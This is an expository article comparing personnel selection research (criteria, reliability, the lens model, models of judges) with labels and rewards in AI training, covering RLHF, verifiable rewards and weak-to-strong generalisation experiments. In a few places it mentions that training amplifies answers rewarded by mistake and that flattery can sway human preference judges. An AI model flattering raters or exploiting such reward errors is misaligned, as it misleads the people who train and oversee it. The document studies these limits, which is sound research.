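# Training on past human judgments or on outcomes: what personnel selection research shows for AI labels and rewards

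## Background: criteria in hiring, labels and rewards in AI training

Personnel selection research, a branch of industrial psychology, studies how employers choose among applicants and how well those choices turn out. For about a century, its basic method has been to compare what an employer knew about people before hiring them with some later record of how they did. AI developers face a similar problem in choosing training data. They can train a model on people's judgments of a piece of work or on records of whether the work succeeded, and the resulting models may differ a good deal.

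Suppose a firm wants software to rank résumés. It has several years of old applications and must give each one a label, which is the answer the software should learn to predict. "Was invited to interview" exists for every applicant. "Was rated highly by the manager" exists only for people the firm hired. "Did the work well" may exist for nobody, because the firm never measured the work. A model that learns from interview invitations will reproduce the recruiters' choices, including their mistakes. If it learns from ratings instead, it will predict what managers think of people, which is closer to what the firm wants to know but is still an opinion.

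Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied 88,666 applications to a firm in this position, a Fortune 500 company that recruits for consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters who never meet the applicants reject 95 percent of them based on their résumés. The rest have a first interview and then a round with employees they might work under. The hiring team then grades each candidate on technical skill, communication and cultural fit, and votes. About 90 percent of interviews end without a hire, so roughly one applicant in two hundred joins. Li and colleagues defined an applicant's quality as the likelihood of being hired if interviewed, and so of meeting the firm's own standards, "whatever that may be". They had performance ratings and promotion records for only a small subset of the people hired.

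Other projects use criteria further removed from job performance. The screening model in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (2021) learned to predict whether an applicant received a callback. According to *Decision Traces* (2026), hiring systems typically analyse résumés without any link to later performance.

The developer of an AI coding assistant has similar options. She can show people two answers and record which one they prefer, run the code and record whether it passes a test, or wait a year and find out whether the program still works. A preference is a judgment label, a training label that records what a person decided, rated or preferred. A passed test is an outcome label, which records what happened afterwards.

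### Predictors, criteria and validity

A predictor is information available before the decision, such as a test score, a résumé item or a model's input feature. A criterion is the measure of success used to check a hiring test or a model. *Procedures in employment psychology*, a 1926 handbook by Walter Bingham and Max Freyd, named output, rate of advancement and length of service as criteria. *Criterion Theory and Development*, a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), lists absenteeism, turnover and job performance among the most common today.

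The validity coefficient is the correlation between a prediction and a criterion. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), a National Research Council study of how the US armed forces measured job performance, illustrates a correlation of .40 with an invented example. Of 400 people, 100 have low test scores, 200 have middling scores and 100 have high scores. Of the low scorers, 47 are unacceptable at the job and 2 are superior. Of the high scorers, 2 are unacceptable and 15 are superior. The National Research Council describes a correlation of this size as not unusual in practice.

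It is near the top of what single hiring tools achieve. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports average validities of .42 for structured interviews, .33 for work samples (trial pieces of the job) and .07 for years of job experience. Validity varies widely around these averages. For structured interviews, it should fall between .18 and .66 in 80 percent of settings.

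### Reliability and two kinds of error

Any such figure depends on how well the criterion was measured. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, defines reliability as the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences between people and not from measurement error. In practice, researchers estimate it as the share of the variance that would recur with another rater or on another occasion.

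Unreliability pulls correlations toward zero. Charles Spearman worked out by how much in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the predictor × reliability of the criterion)

In an example from *The attenuation of correlation coefficients* (Trafimow, 2016), the true correlation is .8 and both measures have a reliability of .7, so a researcher should expect to observe a correlation of .8 × √(.7 × .7) = .56. Researchers can also reverse the formula to estimate the true correlation from the observed one. Selection researchers usually correct only for unreliability in the criterion, since an employer has to use the test with its measurement error. Sackett and colleagues took .60 as the typical reliability of a measure of overall job performance. The square root of .60 is about .77, and dividing an observed correlation of .30 by it gives .39.

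The formula deals only with random error, which for training a model means error in a judgment that no available predictor can predict. For example, a recruiter may have been tired, or may have read a résumé just after a very good one. Gottfredson notes that, given enough data, an unreliable criterion leads to the same choice of predictors as a reliable one, provided that both measure the same kind of performance. The unreliable criterion gives proportionally smaller weights, but the equations fitted to the two criteria still pick the same people.

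Systematic error depends on the predictors, so a model can learn it. Li and colleagues cite Rivera's ethnography of elite professional services firms, in which one recruiter said, "Anyone who plays squash I love". If applicants list squash on their résumés, a model fitted to this recruiter's decisions will give squash a positive weight. Training on more of the recruiter's decisions would make the estimate of that weight more precise but would not remove the error.

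Measuring reliability does not reveal this problem. If every recruiter in the firm loves squash players, they agree with each other, which counts as high reliability. An error can also recur across ratings and still be random for a model. A manager who dislikes a worker's voice will probably still dislike it next year, and a second rating by the same manager would reproduce the effect. But a résumé does not reveal voices, so for a résumé model this prejudice is random error unless voice correlates with something on the page, such as place of birth.

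### The ultimate criterion and the ladder of labels

A judgment contains error only relative to something it should have matched. In 1949 the psychologist Robert Thorndike called this the ultimate criterion and defined it as "the complete final goal of a particular type of selection or training" (quoted by the National Research Council). The textbook chapter *Evaluating Criterion* quotes his remark that it is "very complex and never completely accessible". The chapter uses two overlapping circles to show how the ultimate criterion for an office job differs from the actual criterion, which is the measure used in practice. Typing speed and punctuality lie in the overlap. Written communication and creativity belong to the ultimate criterion, but the actual criterion omits them (criterion deficiency). Liking and attractiveness affect the actual criterion but are not part of the goal (criterion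 contamination).

Gottfredson describes a chain that leads from an organisation's goal to a measure of performance. The organisation has a goal, such as military readiness, and forms a theory about which kind of performance serves it. Someone then builds a measure of that performance. Each link is a hypothesis that could be wrong. Employers can check a hiring test against a criterion, but they generally have no further standard for checking the criterion itself.

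The labels available to an employer form a rough ladder toward the ultimate criterion.

| Label | What it records | Who has one |
|---|---|---|
| Screening decision | A recruiter's choice after reading a résumé | All applicants |
| Offer or hire | The interviewers' vote and, for a hire, the applicant's acceptance | People interviewed |
| Supervisor rating | A manager's opinion of the work | People hired |
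| Measured output | Sales, production, or tasks done correctly under observation | People hired into jobs where someone measures these |
| Long-run result | What the person contributed over years | Very few people, if any |

Measures on higher rungs also have weaknesses. Gottfredson reports that critics found that production records and sales figures were incomplete and were affected by working conditions outside the worker's control. But a label on a lower rung can be easy to predict and still be a poor guide to the rungs above it. The standard example is the selection of American pilots in the Second World War.

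To find out what its tests predicted, the Army Air Force sent 1,311 men into pilot training without any aptitude requirement. The National Research Council recounts that every man in the lowest of nine score bands failed to complete the course, compared with 23.9 percent of those in the highest band. The tests were clearly good at predicting who would finish training. Navy psychologists under John Jenkins then looked for a criterion from combat. They asked 2,872 experienced combat pilots to name two men they would gladly fly with and two they would not want on their wing. None of the tests predicted these nominations to any marked degree.

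The combat result is weaker evidence than the training result. The criterion was again a set of opinions, 60 percent of the 4,325 men named were nominated only once, and the comparison left out anyone who had failed training. However, an Army programme that also used administrative records and photographs of bombing strikes reached the same conclusion. Completion of training was a sensible criterion for a service short of training places, but men who met it would not necessarily perform well in combat.

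Supervisor ratings need particular care because selection research commonly treats them as outcomes. They are the most common criterion outside the military because, according to the National Research Council, they are easy and cheap to obtain and clients find it plausible that supervisors can judge the people they supervise. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, object that the validity estimates by Sackett and colleagues quoted above rest mainly on supervisors' ratings. Sackett and colleagues also say that it is often unclear what a measure of "overall performance" included. The finding that interviews predict job performance at .42 therefore mostly shows how well interviewers' impressions predict supervisors' impressions.

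How much this matters depends on the predictor. Cucina and Hayes reanalysed older studies of general mental ability tests. The average validity was .27 when the criterion was supervisors' ratings and .49 when it was hands-on tests, in which an observer watches workers carry out set tasks. Both figures allow for the unreliability of the criterion, so noise in the ratings cannot explain the gap, and the two criteria must measure partly different things. Researchers disagree about which is closer to the goal. Sackett and colleagues regard a short observed test as a measure of what people can do at full effort, while employers often want to know what they do on an ordinary day.

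### Labels and rewards in AI training

The simplest way to use labels is supervised learning. A developer collects pairs of inputs and labels, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. This process doesn't test whether the labels are worth imitating. The résumé screener is trained this way. So is a language model (a system that has learned to continue text) in the first stage of becoming an assistant, when it learns to imitate example answers.

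Reinforcement learning trains a model with scores instead of examples to copy. The model produces answers, each answer receives a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people's preferences. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. The reward model usually learns from pairs of answers. It scores each answer, and the difference between the two scores determines the predicted probability that a person prefers one to the other. With the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, equal scores mean a probability of 50 percent and a lead of one point means about 73 percent.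 The reward model is what selection research calls a model of the judge, a statistical model fitted to a person's judgments. Lambert calls its signal "at best a proxy objective".

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with an automatic check. A program compares the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs the generated code through unit tests, which are short programs that compare what the code does with what it should do. The model earns a reward only if the check succeeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises developers to make a task verifiable wherever they can, because flattery has no effect on a program that checks whether tests pass. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which shares its title with Lambert's book, observes that verifiable rewards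 contain less noise than preferences, but that successes may be rare and the reward usually captures a narrow notion of quality. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) points out that the method also depends on good reference answers that are easy to check, which confines it largely to mathematics and code.

A preference between two answers resembles a supervisor's rating, and a passed test resembles measured output. Neither measures the long-run result, such as whether other programmers can maintain the code. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) studies "semi-verifiable" rewards, which fall between preferences and tests. A judge, often itself a language model, decides whether an answer meets each item on a written list of criteria, and the reward is a weighted total of these verdicts. The study compares the verifier used in training with a more trusted "golden" verifier and treats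 both as approximations to an unattainable oracle. It cautions that agreement with the golden verifier does not establish correctness. The oracle corresponds to Thorndike's ultimate criterion in hiring.

The analogy is weaker in one respect. An employer chooses among existing people, and a bad criterion leads it to choose the wrong ones. Training changes the system being judged, so whatever is rewarded becomes more frequent, including answers rewarded by mistake. Hiring researchers have seen a mild version of this when employers use performance measures to reward or punish, which gives supervisors and workers a reason to game them. Gottfredson cites Bartlett's finding that scores collected for research were sometimes uncorrelated with scores on the same measure collected for performance appraisal.

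## What a model trained on human judgments keeps and what it averages out

A model trained on a recruiter's decisions has no information about how anyone later performed. It may still predict performance better than the recruiter, because it averages out the recruiter's random error, but it keeps the systematic error. Psychologists measured both effects decades ago, using judges who made predictions from a fixed set of numbers.

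In a typical experiment, a judge makes predictions about a set of cases, each described by the same predictors. The researcher fits a linear regression to these predictions to find the weight for each predictor that best reproduces them. The resulting formula is the model of the judge. The researcher then compares the predictions of both the judge and the model with the true answers, which were not used to fit the model.

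Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, explained why a model of a clinician's judgments might outperform the clinician. A clinician "has his days" and may judge the same case differently on different occasions, while a formula gives the same answer every time. But the formula loses any valid reasoning that a weighted sum can't express. Which effect is larger depends on the judge and the task.

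### The lens model equation

The tool for separating the two effects is the lens model equation, which Kenneth Hammond and his colleagues developed from Egon Brunswik's work on perception. It needs two regressions on the same predictors, one fitted to the judgments and one fitted to the criterion. Goldberg states it as follows:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

- r_a is the judge's validity, the correlation between the judgments and the criterion.
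- R_e is the predictability of the criterion, its correlation with the best linear prediction from these predictors.
- R_s is the judge's consistency, the correlation between the judgments and the model of the judge.
- G is the matching index, the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions.
- C is the correlation between the two sets of leftovers, meaning the parts of the judgments and of the criterion that the regressions fail to explain.

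The equation is an identity, so it holds for any judge and any data. Each judgment is the sum of a predicted part and a leftover, and so is each value of the criterion. The leftovers from a regression are uncorrelated with every predictor, so the predicted part of one quantity cannot correlate with the leftover of the other. The judge's validity therefore comes only from correlation between the two predicted parts, which gives the first term, and correlation between the two leftovers, which gives the second.

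A positive C means that the judge used valid information that the weighted sum left out. Perhaps two test scores matter only in combination, or the judge noticed a fact that was not among the predictors.

Now replace the judge with the model of the judge. The model reproduces its own predictions perfectly, so R_s becomes 1, the second term disappears, and the validity of the model is

r_m = G·R_e

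Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the model has higher validity than the judge when G·R_e·(1−R_s), the validity the judge lost by departing from the formula, is larger than C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²), the validity the judge gained by departing from it.

### Goldberg's 29 clinicians

Goldberg applied the equation to data that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected on 861 psychiatric patients at seven American hospitals and clinics. Each patient had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. The predictors were the patient's 11 scores on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long personality questionnaire. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated every patient from least to most psychotic from these scores alone. Meehl had picked a task on which a weighted sum should do badly, because clinicians believed that the pattern across the scales mattered more than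 the separate scores.

| | Typical clinician | Average of all 29 clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Matching index, G | .68 | .72 |
| Predictability of the diagnosis, R_e | .46 | .46 |
| Consistency, R_s | .77 | .89 |
| Correlation of leftovers, C | .08 | .13 |
| Validity of the judgments, r_a | .28 | .35 |
| Validity of the model, G·R_e | .31 | .33 |

For the typical clinician, the first term of the equation is .68 × .46 × .77 = .24 and the second is .08 × .89 × .64 = .05. Their sum, .29, differs slightly from the reported validity of .28 because the entries are rounded averages over 29 people. The model of the typical clinician has a validity of .68 × .46 = .31. This gain is small but consistent. The model was more valid than the clinician for 86 percent of the 29, and no clinician beat the model by a sizable margin.

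Averaging the 29 ratings for each patient helped more. Goldberg found that the averages had a validity of .35, because the random errors of 29 people largely cancel. Fitting a model to these averages lowered validity slightly, to .33. There was little random error left to remove, and the model lost some valid judgment that a weighted sum couldn't capture.

Both results are well below .46, the validity of the best linear prediction when Goldberg fitted the weights to the true diagnoses. That figure is slightly inflated because he fitted and tested the weights on the same patients, but a much simpler formula, which adds three of the scales and subtracts two others, reached .44. Most of the gap comes from the matching index, G. The clinicians weighted the scales wrongly, and since G was still only .72 after averaging, many of them must have made the same mistakes. Goldberg quotes a warning from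 Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that a model inherits the judges' "common misconceptions about the validity of any of the information".

Models of individual clinicians ranged in validity from .16, which implies a G of about .35, to .43, which implies a G of about .93. Copying the clinician with the most valid model would be better than copying the group, but Goldberg found no dependable way to identify that person without the diagnoses. Consistency was unrelated to accuracy, and clinicians who disagreed with the group produced models that were either much better or much worse than average.

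### The ceiling for any label

The formula G·R_e also applies to models that are not linear and to labels that do not come from people. Suppose that a model has enough data to learn the average label for every combination of predictors. Call what it has learned f, and call the best possible prediction of the goal from the same predictors g. Whatever g leaves unexplained is unrelated to the predictors, and so it is unrelated to f, which depends only on them. The model can therefore correlate with the goal only through g:

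correlation of f with the goal = (correlation of f with g) × (correlation of g with the goal) = G·R_e

In this general version, G covers every pattern the model can represent, including combinations of predictors that a weighted sum would miss. Random error in the labels does not lower this ceiling, but the model needs more data to get close to it. In a linear regression, doubling the variance of the random error doubles the number of labels needed for equally precise weights. Goldberg's models of clinicians did worse with fewer labels. When fitted to half the patients, they beat the clinicians on the other half in 86 percent of comparisons. When fitted to a tenth of the patients, they won 72 percent of comparisons.

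Systematic error does lower the ceiling, because it lowers G, and the size of the loss depends on the type of mistake. Suppose job performance depends equally on two uncorrelated predictors, a test score and a work sample, and the best prediction from them has a validity of .50. Suppose also that playing squash is unrelated to either predictor and has no effect on performance, and that all three are measured on the same scale. The table shows how well a model would predict performance after learning different recruiters' policies from unlimited data.

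| What the recruiter rewards, on average | G | Validity of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Test + work sample | 1.00 | .50 |
| 2 × test + work sample | .95 | .47 |
| Test + work sample + squash | .82 | .41 |
| Test + work sample + 2 × squash | .58 | .29 |
| Test − work sample | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the test's weight barely reduces the model's accuracy. Giving weight to something irrelevant reduces it much more, and weighting a relevant predictor in the wrong direction can ruin the model. Irrelevant influences are common in supervisors' ratings, which the next section examines.

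The ceiling depends on the model being flexible enough, and having enough data, to learn the average label. It also depends on the training cases resembling the cases the model will be used on, which is not true when outcomes exist only for people whom someone chose to hire. The formula describes a model that only predicts, so it does not cover what happens when people or other models adapt to the predictions.

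Finally, a correlation measures how well the model ranks cases and ignores the average level of the scores. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth point out in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* (2021) that the lens model equation leaves out bias in that level. A recruiter who marks everyone one point too low has the same G as a recruiter with the right average. The error does harm if the firm hires everyone above a fixed mark, but not if it hires the ten best applicants. Marking down only one group of applicants, however, changes the ranking and lowers G whenever the predictors reveal who belongs to the group.

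### What judges contribute

Goldberg's explanation was that judges follow a sound policy inconsistently and that the model recovers the policy. Dawes tested this in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). If the model predicts better than the judges because it has captured their expertise, it should also beat a formula with random weights. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had built 10,000 such formulas for each of five tasks. They chose the sign of each weight so that, for example, higher test scores always counted in a student's favour, and drew its size at random.

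One of the five tasks was graduate admissions at the University of Oregon, which Dawes had first studied in 1971. In 1969 the psychology faculty rated 111 students admitted over the previous few years. Dawes compared these ratings with each student's standardised test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their college, all known at admission. The admissions committee's ratings correlated only .19 with the later faculty ratings. That figure comes from only 23 students, because the committee kept changing its rating scale, and the outcome being predicted is again a set of opinions.

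Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, ran a similar test on hiring, using records of 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. After interviews, tests and group exercises, psychologists with doctorates had rated each candidate on seven dimensions, such as leadership and communication, and then overall. For each of three samples, Yu and Kuncel combined the seven scores using 10,000 sets of random positive weights and correlated the totals with supervisors' later ratings. In the table, the first five rows come from Dawes and the last three from Yu and Kuncel.

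| Task | Judges | Model of the judge | Random weights (average) | Equal weights | Best-fitting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Student grades, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .69 |
| Student grades, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .69 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .54 |
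| Artificial values of ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | .97 |
| Managers, financial firm (231) | .17 | – | .18 | .19 | .25 |
| Managers, food retailer, 1980s (195) | .16 | – | .34 | .33 | .40 |
| Managers, food retailer, 1989–1999 (421) | .13 | – | .24 | .22 | .30 |

In Dawes's five tasks, the model of the judge always beats the judge, but random weights do about as well as the model, and equal weights always do better. The results for fitted weights in the final column are somewhat inflated because researchers chose those weights to fit the same cases. When Dawes and Corrigan tested fitted weights on new cases, the weights did worse than equal weights in three of the four tasks that have a figure for this test.

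In Yu and Kuncel's study, sums that used the same random weights for every candidate were more valid than the experts' overall ratings in 77 percent of the runs at the financial firm and in every run at the retailer. When Yu and Kuncel drew new random weights for each candidate, the sums' average validity fell to .09, .16 and .12. The experts' ratings at the retailer were hardly more valid than these sums.

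The experts still contributed something in these comparisons, because the seven scores that the random weights combined were expert judgments. Each sample also pooled ratings from 23 to 30 assessors, so differences in strictness between assessors would have lowered the experts' validity even if each assessor was consistent. A model trained on all the assessors' ratings would also average out much of that variation.

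Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which information matters and in which direction, but bad at combining it. The clearest example is Hillel Einhorn's study of patients with Hodgkin's disease, a fatal cancer at the time. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, coded several features of each, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, so a model trained on them would have had a matching index close to zero, however many biopsies the doctors rated. The doctors' coding of individual features did predict survival, but only after Einhorn fitted the features' weights to the survival times.

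High agreement with judges is therefore a poor sign of validity. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) reports that a formula could have screened out 55 percent of the applicants the Oregon committee rejected without excluding any it accepted. The formula predicted the committee's decisions very well, but the committee's own ratings had a validity of .19.

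### How often the model wins

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks and 1,110 models of judges. It excluded studies in which judges received feedback on their accuracy, since people who make such decisions in real life rarely get any. On average, a model's validity was .07 higher than its judge's (95 percent confidence interval .01 to .13). Colin Camerer's 1981 review also found that such models worked well across many kinds of task, but it included artificial laboratory tasks.

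Kaufmann and Wittmann split the tasks by type of criterion. The average gain was .08 for the 33 tasks with an objective criterion, such as bankruptcy or survival, and .07 for the 15 tasks where the criterion was a test score. For the four tasks where the criterion was another person's judgment, it was .03, with an interval from −.19 to .25. Four tasks are too few to show that the gain is really smaller for judgment criteria. Because the gain appears with objective criteria, it can't simply reflect one set of opinions predicting another.

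The gain was .12 for novices and .03 for experts, and the experts' interval included zero. A smaller gain for experts would make sense if they were more consistent, but the difference reversed when Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected a subset of the studies for measurement error, and the overall gain rose to .23. Only one study had tested experts and novices on the same tasks.

### When judges beat their models

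Kaufmann and Wittmann found 10 tasks in which the model was no better than the judge. In one study, clinicians and students estimated people's IQ from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test and beat their models by .14 to .19. Polygraph examiners beat theirs by .06. In one of Goldberg's seven samples, a group of 181 patients, the typical clinician had a validity of .20 and the typical model .13. In the lens model equation, the difference comes from C, which was .19 in that sample compared with .08 overall, because the clinicians were responding to something real that the weighted sum left out.

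In the only hiring task among the 52, the models also predicted less well than the people whose judgments they were fitted to. Sixteen managers at an insurance company predicted the success of sales agents from written profiles, and the validity of their predictions was .08 higher than that of their models. According to Doherty and colleagues, each manager judged 200 profiles, and each profile contained 66 pieces of information, which gives about three profiles per predictor. Dawes recommends at least 15 or 20 per predictor before trusting fitted weights. The models reproduced the managers' judgments only moderately well, with correlations from .45 to .70 on new profiles, so they may have predicted less well because they had too little data.

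A model of a person's judgments can also do worse than that person because the researcher gave it the predictors in an unhelpful form. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to identify the 30 of 60 firms that had gone bankrupt, using five financial ratios. The officers were right about 74 percent of the firms, the models fitted to their judgments were right about 72 percent, and 77 percent of the officers beat their own models. Goldberg noticed that some of the ratios had very lopsided distributions. After he rescaled them and refitted the models, 72 percent of the models beat their officers. A single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80 percent of the firms correctly, which was better than either the officers or their models.

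A judge is most likely to beat a model when the judge has information the model lacks. Meehl's standard example is a broken leg, a rare fact that overrides everything else in the file. Dawes and colleagues found few studies in which experts beat a statistical formula. In the medical studies among these, the doctors had examined the patients, while the formula used only recorded data. If such doctors supplied training labels, a model limited to the recorded data would average out what they learned from the examinations as if it were random error, even though it may be the best part of their judgment. The remedy is to record the extra information and use it as a predictor.

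### Chess models that outplay their teachers

Unlike a regression, which returns the average judgment, a language model that imitates people learns how often they give each possible answer. By default it draws its own answers in the same proportions, so it also reproduces their random errors.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to predict the next move in chess games from the website Lichess, using only games between players below a certain rating. The training data included the moves and the result of each game but not the players' ratings. They then varied the temperature, a setting that controls how a model chooses among likely moves. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move with the probability it assigns to the players making that move. Close to 0, it always plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability.

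The difference matters in a position where, for example, 60 percent of players find the best move and the rest choose various poor ones. At a temperature of 1, the model also finds the best move 60 percent of the time. At a temperature close to 0, it plays that move every time, as if the players had voted. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their idealised setting, a model at a temperature of 1 can never outperform the best of the people it imitates. A low temperature makes this possible if the people's errors are random or if different people are good at different things.

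The experimental results matched the theory. At a temperature close to 0, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. Most of the improvement came in a few positions, presumably those where a weak player is most likely to blunder. For the weaker model, the share of moves matching the first choice of Stockfish, a strong chess program, rose from 23 to 30 percent.

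The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 who does the same. They found that the stronger group's moves varied less in common positions, which supports this explanation. In lens model terms, voting raises consistency but doesn't change the matching index. If 60 percent of players fall into the same trap, a model at a low temperature will fall into it every time. Zhang and colleagues stress that the effect only removes errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

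### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Chess players make many random errors. A harder test is to train a model on labels whose errors are all, in principle, learnable. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI ran this test in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using language models of the GPT-4 generation, which newer systems have long since overtaken. They wanted to know how well people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the people.

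They first trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels for a task. The supervisor then labelled new examples, and a much larger model, the student, learned from those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels. They measured how much of the performance gap between the supervisor and this comparison model the student closed. If the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, the student 70 percent and the comparison model 80 percent, the student has closed half the gap.

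Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, the share recovered ranged from almost nothing with the smallest supervisors to more than 40 percent with supervisors close to the student in size. When predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, as a reward model must, students usually recovered about 10 percent. The "correct" labels in that task were also human preferences, so the experiment does not show how well any of the models identified the better answer.

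A supervisor of this kind gives the same label to the same input each time, so it makes no random errors, like those of a tired recruiter, for a student to average out. The students improved because some of the small model's mistakes followed patterns that the large model didn't readily learn. Whether a model can learn an error therefore depends on the model as well as on the label. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did.

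Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a result that makes this precise for numerical predictions. Measuring every difference as an average squared error, they showed that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor

If the supervisor's error is .30 and the trained student still disagrees with the supervisor by .10, then the student's error is at most .20. Training picks the function closest to the supervisor's labels from all those the student can represent. If the truth is also among those functions, training removes the part of the supervisor's error that the student cannot represent, keeps the part that it can, and leaves the student no further from the truth than the supervisor. The bound also requires that the student can represent any blend of two functions it can represent,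 which holds when training adjusts only the last layer of the network. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification.

Goldberg's regressions did the same thing to his clinicians' judgments. Fitting a weighted sum removed the effects of the clinicians' moods, which it could not represent, but kept their mistaken weights, which it could. The comparison also explains why the clinicians did better than their models in the sample of 181 patients. The guarantee requires that the student can represent the truth, and part of the truth in that sample was a pattern that no weighted sum could express.

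Charikar and colleagues' guarantee does not weaken as data accumulate, because their student can never represent some of the supervisor's errors. Fully training a large network usually removes this limit, because the network can represent everything a smaller one does. Burns and colleagues noted that with unlimited data such a student should imitate its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap. They saw early signs of this when the student was much larger than the supervisor: its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered a further 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks, but finding that moment required correct labels.

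Two papers from 2025 support this. *Distillation Scaling Laws* describes language models trained on between 8 billion and 512 billion tokens, or pieces of text, to match the outputs of a smaller model. The larger model outperformed its teacher only when data were limited. With enough data, its error rose again until it matched the teacher's. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun analysed mathematically how a simple network learns from an even simpler one. With abundant data, the student corrected wrong labels early in training, but the researchers observed that further training could undo some of the improvement.

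Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, identified several ways a student can outperform its teacher in simple models. A teacher may have fitted the noise in its training data too closely, and a student with stronger constraints can correct for that. A student may also learn the easy features of a task from its teacher and draw the hard ones from its earlier training. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise uses complementary knowledge to explain how a student that is 60 percent accurate could learn from a teacher that is 70 percent accurate and reach 75 percent. On this account, the student can add little where both are wrong in the same way.

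Training on human labels may give worse results than these experiments suggest. Burns and colleagues point out that their large models were not specifically trained to imitate small ones, whereas language models learn from large amounts of human writing and are already good at predicting what people will say. A human rater's typical mistakes may be among the easiest patterns for them to learn.

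## Supervisors' ratings and criterion contamination

A firm that wants to train a résumé screener on job performance will probably have to use supervisors' ratings, since few employers record performance any other way. How good the model can be depends on how much the ratings reflect the supervisor rather than the worker, and on whether different supervisors make the same mistakes.

### How closely two supervisors agree

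To measure the reliability of ratings, researchers usually ask two supervisors to rate the same workers and correlate the two sets. For many years, selection researchers put this correlation at .52, a figure from a 1996 meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) by Chockalingam Viswesvaran, Deniz Ones and Frank Schmidt. Salgado and Moscoso (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings*, point out that about three-quarters of its 14,650 people came from a single study, in which Hannah Rothstein collected ratings of 9,975 supervisors at 79 companies. One rater was the supervisor's direct manager, but the other only had to be in a good position to judge the supervisor's performance.

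The 1996 meta-analysis also estimated a correlation of .81 between a supervisor's earlier and later ratings. So supervisors agree fairly well with their own earlier ratings and much less with each other. Lasting differences between supervisors seem to cause more of the disagreement than passing moods do.

Two newer meta-analyses found closer agreement between raters, both estimating interrater reliability at .65. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) pooled 132 samples with a method that stops a few large studies from dominating the average. *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings* (Speer, Delacruz and colleagues, 2023) included only the 22 samples in which both raters directly supervised the worker.

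| Meta-analysis | Ratings | Correlation between two raters |
|---|---|---|
| Viswesvaran and colleagues | Overall performance | .52 |
| Salgado and Moscoso | Collected for research | .61 |
| | Collected for administrative use | .45 |
| Zhou and colleagues | All jobs | .65 |
| | Managerial jobs | .57 |
| | Other jobs | .68 |
| Speer and colleagues | Direct supervisors, all purposes | .65 |
| | Collected for research | .67 |
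| | In operational use | .60 |

The validity that researchers report for a hiring test depends on which reliability figure they use for supervisors' ratings. An observed validity of .30 becomes .42 after correction for a reliability of .52, but .37 after correction for a reliability of .65. Zhou and colleagues advise against using any single average, because supervisors agree less about managers than about other workers.

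For a firm that trains a model on its own records, the purpose of the ratings may matter more. Such ratings are administrative, meaning they helped to decide pay or promotion. Salgado and Moscoso found much lower agreement for these ratings than for ratings that supervisors gave only for research, and Speer and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction. Supervisors whose ratings have consequences may have aims other than accuracy, such as encouraging someone or avoiding a quarrel. In an experiment by Richard Klimoski and Lawrence Inks, raters gave higher ratings when they expected to explain them face to face to the person being rated.

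### Why supervisors disagree

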